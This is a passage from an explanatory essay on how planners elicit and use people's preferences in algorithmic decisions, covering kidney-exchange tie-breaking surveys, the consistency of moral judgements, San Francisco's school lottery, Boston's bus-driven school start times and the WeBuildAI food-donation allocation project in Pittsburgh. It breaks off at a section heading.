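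They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs overall in both cases. Without the scores, the rate was about the same for every profile. With them, the algorithm matched patients with the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Although the scores are used only to break ties, they can make a large difference to these patients' chances of a match.

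The sizes of the scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the algorithm matched almost the same patients. A model used this way mainly has to rank the profiles correctly. Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. That would need finer categories than "30 or 70" and advice from patients, surgeons and other experts. Their participants had to guess, for example, how serious skin cancer in remission is.

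### The same question on different days

Researchers who ask each survey question only once assume that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by giving people 60 comparisons between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the comparisons in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They ran two studies and analysed answers from 19 people in one and 52 in the other.

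In the larger study, three of the repeated comparisons had a fairly obvious answer, and people departed from their usual answer to these at most 1% of the time. On three controversial comparisons, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. In the smaller study, which described patients by four features instead of five, people departed from their usual answer to the harder comparisons about 5% to 10% of the time.

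One of the controversial comparisons was between an underweight patient who had an elderly dependant and would gain 10 years of life, and an obese patient who had no dependants and would gain 20. The patients also differed in waiting time and in how much they could work afterwards. The answers split 53% to 47%, but most of the disagreement was between people. On average, participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time, compared with about 59% for someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 showings.

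Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores, the more often that person's answer changed, and this closeness was the best predictor of changes. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain the changes, since the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on all five. Haste did not explain them either. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6.

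The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions from two models of the same person matched 79.6% of the time on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. The gap between people's agreement with themselves and with strangers may be larger than these figures suggest, because models fitted to only 60 answers are imprecise. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, predictions from different sessions still matched only 88.6% of the time, so somewhat more than half of the apparent inconsistency would have arisen even if nobody had changed their mind.

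### Noise, learning or a preference formed on the spot

If the changes in people's answers are noise, a developer should average them out. If people are learning what they think, their later answers should count for more. If they form a new preference each time they answer, there may be no settled answer. The developer then has to decide which circumstances produce an answer worth following.

If the changes in answers were noise, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that they'd occur mainly in close calls, as they did. Indifference would also explain the pattern, since someone who sees no reason to prefer one patient over the other can pick either without being inconsistent. But people who work out a preference on the spot would also find close calls hard and take longer over them. The participants answered the same type of question every time, so the study can't show whether a different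 type would have reversed their choices, as pricing did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked for different kinds of change. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers split participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their answers were and by how well the models of their separate sessions agreed.

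| | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers, stable models** | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| **Stable answers, changing models** | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
| **Changing answers, stable models** | 55 | Went on using many features in much the same way |
| **Changing answers, changing models** | 153 | Went on using many features, with shifting weights |

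The 196 people who came to rely on fewer features may have been working out what mattered most to them, or they may have been getting tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should trust the later answers if people were learning, but the earlier ones if they were tired. The 153 people whose weights shifted may have changed their minds, but random answers would also make the fitted weights shift.

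Models trained on an individual's own answers made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the 153 than for the 147. Some of that gap is inevitable, since no model can predict random answers. But in three of four tests, errors for the 153 also increased as more questions separated the prediction from the training data. Random answers alone would make predictions equally bad throughout, so some of these people's preferences, or at least their ways of answering, were probably drifting. The study lasted little more than a week, so it can't show how out of date a model would become in a year.

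### How people explain their choices

Records of choices don't include reasons, so Keswani and some of the same colleagues also interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Each interviewee imagined serving on a hospital committee, discussed which features of patients should count, and explained their choices in three comparisons, including two difficult ones from the earlier stability research.

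A dozen interviewees thought having dependents was relevant, although only 18 of Freedman and colleagues' 100 participants had named it without prompting. The interview study was small and asked a different question, but the contrast suggests that the tie-breaking rule left out something many people care about because nobody asked them about it directly.

The interviewees' reasoning also departed from fixed weights in several ways:

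- Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One of them said of families with one child and families with two that "the suffering is enormous in both situations".
- Some gave a feature more or less weight depending on other features. Two counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young.
- Many ignored small differences, and in hard cases some let a single feature decide, such as years of life gained.
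- A few counted points in favour of each patient, and one of them then gave extra weight to dependents and years of life.

Four interviewees changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their views. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". This is better evidence of a preference forming during the choice than a changed survey answer, because the reason for the change is known. The interview itself may also have prompted the change.

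When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that weighting the features and adding up the results fitted them best. They could say which features mattered more but not by how much, so a statistical model may capture something they can't put into words. People's accounts of their own reasoning may also be wrong, and some participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a policy should work.

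### Predicting a choice and describing the reasoning

A model that adds up weighted features can predict people's choices well even if they don't reason that way. Suppose a committee member cares about years of life gained and whether a patient has children. She counts having children, however many, as equal to 12 extra years. A developer models her choices with a formula that adds seven years for each child. If patients have up to two children and gain 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 years, there are 100 pairs in which she prefers one patient. The formula predicts her choice in 93 of them.

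The errors are not spread evenly, however: four of the seven occur among the 20 pairs in which one patient has one child and the other has two. The formula does even worse when one patient has four children and the other has one. It always selects the patient with four, while she selects whoever would gain more years, so it is wrong half the time. Its accuracy on the original pairs did not reveal this problem.

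The kidney studies give simple models some support. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a model with only three weights, one for each attribute, so that age, drinking and cancer each multiply a patient's score by a fixed factor. The published table seems to list this model's scores in the wrong rows, because the factors don't multiply correctly as printed but do if the scores follow the profiles' numbering. Under this reading, being 70 multiplies the score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and past cancer by 0.29, and the model ranks the eight profiles in the same order as the model that gave each profile its own score. Since only the order mattered much in the simulation, the three weights would have been nearly enough to choose the same patients. However, the weights are averages over 289 people and reveal little about how any one of them reasoned.

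Boerstler and colleagues' results apply to individuals. They gave their weighted model each patient's actual values as well as the differences between patients, which should have improved the fit if people treated, say, one dependant and two as equivalent, but it did not. Even a model that always predicted each participant's usual answer would have been wrong about the controversial comparisons 12% to 14% of the time.

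However, more realistic models aren't necessarily less accurate. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) developed a two-stage model. It first learns how a person edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then combines the edited features by a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry. Ordinary weighted scoring is a special case of this model. They report that their models predicted kidney choices at least as well as earlier kinds of model. They also cite research going back to the psychologist Robyn Dawes in 1979 in which simple models predicted people's responses well. If several models are about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, that accuracy can't show which one describes how people reason.

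Researchers could get better evidence from comparisons on which the models disagree, such as one child against two. They could ask a person to explain her rule, then test it on new patients a week later. If the rule predicted her choices better than weights fitted to her earlier answers, that would justify the more realistic model's extra complexity. If the weights did just as well, even for patients unlike those in the original survey, she might have made up her explanation after choosing. So far, the interviews have collected reasons for only three choices per person. In the 404-person survey, researchers collected many more choices, but they asked people to explain their reasoning only at the end, and only if they had completed all five sessions.

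Such a test would need repeated questions. Comparisons near the point where a person switches from one patient to the other reveal the most about her rule, but Boerstler and colleagues found that answers to these comparisons also change the most. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) similarly concludes that the value of choosing each question based on earlier answers depends on how much a person's answers vary. Researchers could separate learning from fatigue by showing people their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by, or by checking whether the simplification disappears in shorter sessions.

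### Letting AI choose

How closely a model needs to describe people's reasoning depends on what it is for. A kidney exchange that only wants to break ties as most people would could use a model that just predicts their choices well. With a weighted score, the exchange can also tell a patient accurately how the algorithm decided, even if no member of the public reasons that way. But several interviewees wanted more than a model that gives the same answers they would. One worried that AI systems "don't think like me" and might give priority to the wrong things.

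Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Some hoped it would be free of human bias, and one said they would not feel guilty following a fair program. Others feared errors, discrimination against marginalised groups or a lack of empathy. Several said a human should make the final decision, a concern that a more accurate model of the public's choices would not address.

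A hospital could also skip the survey and ask a language model to choose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models 14 comparisons that people had already judged. The models mostly agreed with the majority about age and drinking, but some favored patients with fewer dependents, which most people did not. Overall, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, and one person asked 60 times would also vary less than a crowd.

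The models also rarely expressed indecision, such as by choosing to toss a coin, when the researchers gave them that option. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, but it did not fully reproduce the pattern of human uncertainty. Newer models may do better than those in the study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a hospital would need to survey people to find out.

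## School places in San Francisco and school hours in Boston

When a school district asks parents which school they want for their child, or what time lessons should start, the parents have to live with their answers, unlike the people who compared invented kidney patients. San Francisco and Boston both collected parents' preferences and used optimisation software to make the decisions, and in both cities many families objected to the results. Parents had told the districts what they wanted, so the software did not have to infer it from their behaviour, as a household robot would.

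### From ranked lists to school places

San Francisco began assigning school places by algorithm in 2011. Each family ranked as many schools as it liked. If a school had too many applicants, the district gave priority to siblings of current pupils, then to children from areas with low test scores.

School districts commonly use one of two algorithms for this. Deferred acceptance works as follows:

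1. Every family applies to its first choice.
2. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected families apply to their next choice. That school compares them with the children it has already accepted, and may drop one of those to make room.
4. The process ends when there are no more rejections, and the provisional places become final.

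Suppose three families want places at three schools, Oak, Park and Bay, and each school has one place left.

| Family | Ranking | Priority at Oak | Priority at Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Garcia** | Park, Oak, Bay | Highest | Middle |
| **Lee** | Oak, Park, Bay | Lowest | Highest |
| **Novak** | Oak, Park, Bay | Middle | Lowest |

The Lees and the Novaks both apply to Oak, which accepts the Novaks and rejects the Lees. The Lees then apply to Park and displace the Garcias, who apply to Oak and displace the Novaks. Park rejects the Novaks too, so they end up at Bay, while the Garcias and the Lees each get their second choice.

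Families can safely list schools in their true order of preference because a school ignores how high a family ranked it. The Lees lost nothing at Park by trying Oak first, since Park's earlier acceptance was only provisional. The Novaks would have ended up at Bay however they had ordered the three schools.

According to *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021), San Francisco used a variant of the other common algorithm, top trading cycles. Each school points to the family with the highest priority there, and each family points to its favourite school. Oak points to the Garcias, who point to Park, which points to the Lees, who point to Oak. This closes a loop, so the Garcias and the Lees trade priorities and both get their first choice. The Novaks still get Bay, and they may feel cheated because the Lees got into Oak with a lower priority at Oak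 than theirs. Deferred acceptance would not allow this.

This algorithm also makes it safe for families to rank schools truthfully. The trades open to a family depend on its priorities and on what others want, and they stay open until the family uses one. The family can therefore hold out for the school it likes best without losing a fallback.

### What the lists left out

Both algorithms assume that families know which schools they prefer and trust the system enough to say so. Robertson and colleagues compared such assumptions with what happened in San Francisco. They read the district's policy documents, interviewed 13 parents in 2020, and analysed 128 posts by 83 people in Reddit discussions of the "school lottery". They also had the ranked lists of 4,594 children who applied for kindergarten in 2017. The interviews are the weakest part of the evidence on inequality, because only one of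 the 12 parents who gave their background had a low income, none was Black, and all 12 households included someone with a degree.

The application data show that a ranked list of schools can conceal a problem. In 2017, 96% of children with priority because they lived in areas with low test scores got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. Judged by first choices, the system served the children with priority extremely well. But at the schools they enrolled in, an average of 45.0% of third-graders met the state standard in English, compared with 57.2% at the schools other children enrolled in. The priority did help, since the average for their neighbourhood schools was 31.6%.

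Travel may explain part of the remaining gap. One parent of a child with special needs told the researchers that the district had suggested a school three blocks uphill, and that the family had no car. If parents leave a school off the list because they cannot reach it, the software counts a place at a weaker nearby school as a complete success. But some families may prefer a nearby school for its own sake. Black parents may also have avoided some schools because of racism in mixed classrooms, a concern that the district's African American Parent Advisory Council had raised. The lists do not show which of these reasons applied, and Robertson and colleagues say they cannot settle the question from their sample.

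Many parents had to do a great deal of work before they had a ranking to report. The district had 72 elementary school programmes, and one interviewee compared touring schools to a full-time job. The director of a parents' group described being "faced with an empty list" in KALW's *As SFUSD grapples with lottery system, parents say they want better schools* (2026). Parents filled the list using test scores and what other parents said. Some Reddit users thought that better-off families dismissed good schools because of racist or classist stereotypes. Parents therefore formed some of the preferences they listed from schools' reputations, while families with time for tours could use better evidence.

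Distrust also affected parents' lists of schools. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and one said it "could be bingo in the background". Another had heard from some parents that she should list as many schools as possible, and from others that listing only two would improve her chances. Listing only two does not improve a parent's chances under either algorithm, and it misleads the district about which other schools she would accept.

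It is harder to tell how common such tactics were. Families with the low-test-score priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, while other families ranked 11.6. Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that advantaged families may have been more strategic. But an honest family with poor chances should also submit a long list, and families who were almost certain to get their first choice had little reason to rank many schools.

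A ranking also omits how much worse each choice is than the one above it. Lyndsey Roach, interviewed in The San Francisco Standard's *SF's school lottery drives parents crazy* (2025), listed nine schools for her daughter and got the ninth. Her list would have looked the same if she had thought all nine were excellent.

Robertson and colleagues suggest letting families weight factors such as distance and language programmes instead. This would record some of their reasons, though parents might find exact weights as hard to state as the kidney interviewees did. It also would not help families without a car get to a distant school.

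### Why San Francisco is replacing the system

In December 2018 the school board voted to design a new system. Parents were dissatisfied, and segregation had increased since 2011, although reversing it was the district's first stated goal. The algorithm the board had chosen was designed to satisfy families, and better information about their preferences would not necessarily have reduced segregation. Families of different races and incomes listed different schools, so giving them what they listed would tend to separate their children.

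The first replacement would have limited most families to a few schools in their zone. According to the outline of Stanford University's *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, researchers used families' lists from 2014 to 2019 to predict which schools they would choose under different rules. Any gaps in the lists would also affect the predictions. For example, a family that had never listed a school because of the bus journey would look the same as a family that disliked the school, even if the new plan added a bus.

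The board approved the zones in 2020, but the pandemic, administrative turmoil and budget deficits then delayed them, as the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported in *舊金山聯合學區廢分配抽籤制 學生將自動分配到住家附近小學就讀*. Families therefore kept submitting lists. In March 2026, 69% of them received their first choice, according to district figures in KTVU's *SFUSD families learn school assignments in annual lottery*.

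On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 for a different plan. Every child would have a guaranteed place at a neighbourhood elementary school, and families could apply elsewhere only for citywide options such as language immersion or special education. A rival proposal would have let families apply to any school with space. Zhou (2026) reported in *“Escape Valve” No More*, an article for The Epoch Times, that parents who answered the district's survey preferred the rival proposal, and that about 65% doubted the district would keep the promises attached to the plan it chose.

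So the board knew what the respondents wanted and decided against it. Matt Alexander, a board member, argued that choice lets the families best able to navigate the system escape schools with bad reputations, and that the board must think about all children. Alida Fisher, who voted no, objected to confining families to neighbourhood schools to which the district could not give adequate resources in time. One mother, Adlah Chisti, takes two buses to get her child to a school outside her area. She told KALW in *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026) not to "hold your breath" for improvements closer to home.

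Before the change is final, the district still has to draw the neighbourhood boundaries, place the special programmes and decide whether to keep siblings together. The superintendent must present the details by the end of March 2027, and the board has until 13 April to adopt them. The new rules would first apply to the 2028–29 school year.

### Optimising Boston's school day

Boston's dispute was about when schools start. The city saves money by having each bus serve several schools in a morning, which works only if the schools start at different times. Most start times dated from 1990, when the city sorted schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years but never did. By 2017, more than 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor sleep and health in teenagers. Elementary schools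 tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the software they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the district. One part plans bus routes. It assigns pupils to stops, links the stops into trips, and produces several possible sets of trips for each school. It then picks one set per school so that buses can pass efficiently from one school to the next. Its routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff drew by hand. The district removed 50 buses in the first year and saved nearly $5 million.

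Changing the start times as well could bring the number down to 450. The software gives each pair of schools a cost for each pair of start times, which is low if one bus can serve both schools with little waiting. It adds up these costs and any others that officials choose:

total cost = (weight 1 × bus cost) + (weight 2 × early high-school starts) + …

Officials set the weights. The software then changes the times of one or a few schools at a time, keeping the others fixed, until no such change improves the schedule's score under those weights. Because the result depends on the starting schedule, the software repeats the search from several random schedules and keeps the best result.

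In autumn 2016 the district surveyed parents and staff about their preferences. They rated every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite scored 0:

score = (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating).

They averaged the scores for each school, counting parents twice as heavily as staff, and then weighted the schools by enrolment. Rescaling corrects for people who give high or low ratings to everything, but it also removes information about how much is at stake. Suppose two parents both like 7:15 least and 8:30 best. One rates them 5 and 7, because an early start would be a nuisance. The other rates them 1 and 7, because it would make her lose a job. After rescaling, both have a score of 0 for 7:15 and 1 for 8:30.

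On average, people favoured starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Each additional point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district therefore mostly set the satisfaction scores aside and equitably pursued goals that had emerged from its wider consultation: later high-school starts, fewer elementary schools finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings to spend in classrooms.

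| | Existing times | Proposed times |
|---|---|---|
| **High-school students starting before 8:00** | 74% | 6% |
| **Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00** | 33% | 15% |

The district also expected to shift as much as $18 million into classrooms. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the hour parents valued most. Under the existing times, this was the most common slot only among white students, and just 39% of them had it, according to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review.

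In December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved the policy behind the plan, and the district published the new start times. Times would change at 105 of 125 schools, WBUR (2017) reported, and some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the new times. On 22 December Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan. He wrote in a letter that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times*, 2017).

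### Missing knowledge or conflicting interests

Chang's letter fits the explanation that the planners lacked local knowledge. But some families may have understood the plan and opposed it because it would have made them worse off. One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether families would still have objected if the district had known everything about every household.

Many objections were about facts the survey had not covered. Parents had rated hours one at a time, for a particular school. A parent with children at three schools could not report that 8:30 was fine for each child but that 7:15, 8:30 and 9:30 together would be unmanageable. The ratings also did not show how families had arranged their jobs around the current timetable. Seth Davis, a father interviewed for WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, said a two o'clock dismissal would make it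 very hard for his wife to return to work. The survey had not asked for this knowledge, but it was not tacit, since he could easily put it into words.

Response rates to the survey were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, and Bertsimas and colleagues say the data could not show whether parents with different incomes wanted different hours for their younger children. That gap may have mattered a great deal. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice both opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households had less flexibility to adjust. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance said that a change which inconvenienced some parents would be a "severe hardship" for others. Rescaling the scores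 removed this difference. These groups spoke for families the plan was meant to help, so their opposition is hard to explain as a defence of privilege, although their statements do not show what most of those families thought.

There is also good evidence of conflicting interests. Schools in whiter, richer areas were already more likely to have the popular hours, according to a Boston Globe account that The Living Library excerpted. The MIT team noticed that most critics at a crowded school committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Bertsimas later said, according to K-12 Dive, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture."

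But white students' share of popular start times would also have risen, from 39% to 54%, so the conflict was not simply between white families and everyone else. Families could get a popular start time and still have to find new childcare or change their working hours. With 84% of schools changing their start times, a great many households would have faced some disruption of this kind.

Defenders of the algorithm pointed instead to gaps in what families knew about the plan. The Regulatory Review quoted a column by the MIT professor Joichi Ito, *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, in which he argued that people who understood the goals would agree that the new schedule was better on the whole. He was less sure that privileged families would voluntarily give up good hours to help poorer ones. His claim is plausible, since the consultation reached about 10,000 people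 but did not make clear how much individual schools' hours would shift. But a parent can agree that a schedule is better for the city and still fight it because she would lose her job.

*Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked*, a Boston Globe opinion piece shared by the parents' group QUEST (2017), also defended the software, placing responsibility on the people who set its goals. The software's design supports this view, because it could have penalised moving a school away from its existing time. Bertsimas and colleagues list this among the objectives they explored with the district, but the district did not adopt it as one of its broad goals. The failure therefore lay in how much officials asked about the disruption and how much weight they gave it.

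The complaints differ in how far better information could have resolved them.

| Complaint | What the district could have learned | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Siblings on three timetables** | Which schools share families | Some extra bus costs |
| **Bills for after-school care** | Who would pay, and how much | Whether to spend the savings on helping them |
| **A move from 9:30 to 7:15** | Which households could not adapt | Less change would mean less equity |
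| **Losing a popular hour to another school** | How much each side values it | One side still loses |

Even a perfect model of everyone's preferences would not solve the problem in the last row. If one bus serves two schools and both want to start at 8:30, the model might show that one school's families would suffer much more from an early start. That is a reason to give them the later one, but the other families would still have grounds to object. The district could compensate those families, rotate the hours as the 1990 policy intended, or pay for another bus, and choosing among these options is a decision about fairness.

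The evidence therefore supports both explanations, and no survey showed how many protesters fit each one. The district could have tested them with a revised plan that penalised conflicting sibling timetables and large changes in hours. If opposition had then fallen sharply with the new equity targets still in place, missing knowledge would look like the main problem. Instead, the district presented parents with a finished schedule. WBUR noted in *BPS reschedules start times, parents push back* (2017) that the district's advice included after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but not rerunning the computer to adjust a single school's hours.

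### Showing people the options first

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on school hours in San Francisco. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which policymakers know the goals and constraints but cannot compute a schedule, while researchers can compute one but lack insight into the local situation. The team built an interactive system to combine the policymakers' knowledge with the researchers' computation. San Francisco changed the hours at all 133 of its schools in 2021 and reduced its costs, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

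This is encouraging, but it does not show that a better exchange of information would have saved Boston's plan. California law required San Francisco to change, and its pupils had been learning online during the pandemic. In UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules*, Delarue called it a chance to start with "a clean slate". Families whose routines the pandemic had already disrupted had less to lose from a new timetable.

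*Optimization Meets Participation* applies a similar idea to San Francisco's school zones, with the help of language models. Officials usually ask people for their preferences before showing them any workable map, and people's ideal requirements often can't all be met. Under the proposed method, people look at possible zones and then revise their requirements. This suits preferences that are still unformed, since a parent may not know how much diversity or distance matters to her until she sees the trade-off between them. But she will also see which zone her own house is in, and may argue for a different map out of self-interest.

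## Distributing donated food in Pittsburgh

Software had already produced Boston's new school hours when parents first saw them. Participatory design instead involves people while designers can still change the system. The approach developed in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions worried that computers would make their members' work less skilled and give them less say in how to do it.

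*Scandinavian Design*, an insider's account by Ehn, describes a research project that the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union set up in 1970. Under the original, conventional plan, researchers would study computerised planning systems and local unions would act as reference groups. The union members involved could not apply the findings to their daily work, so the researchers reversed the roles. Groups of workers at four workplaces chose problems they knew from the shop floor, met at least twice a week, and used the researchers as helpers. One result was a 1975 national agreement that gave union representatives access to documentation on computer systems and a chance to comment before management acted.

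A later project, UTOPIA, began in 1981 with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and worked on software for laying out newspaper pages. The designers first interviewed typographers and diagrammed how information flowed through their work. Ehn (1992) writes in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* that this was "not very successful". He explains why with two lessons he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People's plans grow out of their practical skill, as a cook's idea of a pie does, and what a diagram describes depends on how people use it. He also argues for including skilled workers in design, citing Polanyi's view that practical wisdom lies more in what people do than in the rules for doing it. The work went better once the designers built mock-ups on which typographers could lay out pages as if the equipment already existed.

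One mock-up was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. The box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, and they saw that new technology could bring it back in a better form. An interviewer could not have recorded their opinion of desktop printers, because they had none until they could try a mock-up in their work. Making up pages also let them show skills they could not describe.

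According to an account from Bauhaus Dessau, the breakthrough came from prototypes and mock-ups. But the designers and typographers had also begun visiting printing plants and trade shows together and teaching each other their trades, so it's impossible to tell from the project how much each change contributed. Ehn, who was one of the designers, reports no measurement of what the typographers revealed under each method.

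### Choosing what the algorithm should consider

The typographers used their knowledge to help design a tool they would operate themselves. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to put people's judgements directly into an algorithm that makes recommendations. They cite Boston's abandoned timetable as an example of what happens when designers leave out a community's values and constraints.

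The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call it when they have surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation such as a food pantry or shelter to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the food. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but can leave out poorer neighbourhoods. The staff were unsure how to balance saving volunteers time with reaching those neighbourhoods.

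The researchers recruited 23 participants: three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. (A couple who volunteered together counted as one.) Over a year, 15 completed all the individual sessions, and the other eight dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed. All but one of the 23 were white, which the researchers say reflects the makeup of the city's volunteers and charity staff.

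The researchers took the factors for the algorithm from earlier interviews in which people connected with the charity had said what made an allocation fair. They kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data:

- travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of people the organisation serves
- poverty, household income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood
- how long ago it last received a donation, and how many it has had in three months
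- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

The interviewees had also thought it mattered how quickly an organisation could hand out food, but the list did not include this. The researchers also left out addresses and types of organisation, because these could hint at clients' race, age or gender and invite prejudice. That was a good reason, but the omission also prevented participants from using anything relevant they knew about a particular shelter.

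### Learned models and written rules

Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, thinking aloud while deciding who should get the donation. A program then learned one weight for each factor from these answers, as in the kidney studies.

The method resembles Bradley-Terry, except that the random part of each judgement follows a normal distribution. Lee and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, whereas chatbot developers usually pool everyone's comparisons. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the simple weighted sum predicted people's answers best.

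In the next session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor on paper, then tested the rules on a few new pairs. This made some of them notice contradictions. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rule that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

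Finally, participants judged 50 new pairs, and the researchers showed them how both models would have decided. The researchers labelled the models' graphs "Model X" and "Model Y" so that participants would not favour a model because of the method used to build it. A researcher went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model, and five chose the model based on their written rules.

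*WeBuildAI* comes close to testing whether people's own rules predict their later choices better than weights fitted to their earlier ones, which the kidney research did not test. It reports accuracy for 14 people. On average, the learned models matched 83% of their new answers and the written rules matched 78%. The learned model did better for ten people, the written rules for three, and the two tied for one. But many participants had retrained the learned model after writing their rules, so it had the benefit of their more settled views.

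People also cared about things other than accuracy. One man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules although they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He distrusted his own answers to the comparisons and thought a policy should follow from principles. Four others chose their rules because the learned model had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving ever more weight to larger organisations. The researchers would have overruled some people's beliefs if they had used the more accurate model.

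The two methods produced rather different policies for one member of the charity's staff. The comparisons made her think of real deliveries, and the model learned from them gave more weight to travel time, while her written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods. She said she had been thinking idealistically when she wrote the rules, and she chose the learned model because it was closer to what mattered in practice. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers also gave different answers to different kinds of question, but she saw both of her answers together and could choose between them. Another person might have chosen the written rules, and neither choice would show that the rejected policy was a mistake.

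### What the vote kept and discarded

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple and works well despite errors in the estimated rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Most donors agreed that they should have the least influence, since they aren't involved once the food has left.

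The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members. Each of the three staff members therefore counted about five times as much as each of the eight people from recipient organisations, such as pantries and shelters. Participants justified this by saying that the staff knew the whole operation. The vote also included models of eight participants who had left the study before they could check whether the models represented them.

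The individual models measure how much better one recipient is than another, but the vote uses only their rankings. The vote also favours compromises. Suppose two models with equal votes rank four pantries, one as North, Centre, East, South and the other as South, Centre, East, North. If the positions earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, Centre wins with 4 points, although neither model put it first. With hundreds of organisations to rank, the system's list of twelve recommendations often left out every group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices too.

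The screen restores some of the information lost in the vote. For each recommended organisation, it shows the total score, the average rank from each group, and any factors on which the organisation is in the top tenth. A dispatcher can see, for example, that volunteers and staff disagree, and she makes the final decision. Nearly all the participants wanted a person to make that decision. One staff member explained that a computer would never know that somebody at a particular place "loves peaches and they make peach pies". None of the eight factors could record this, so the charity can use such knowledge only if dispatchers have the time and permission to depart from the list.

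### Comparison with past deliveries

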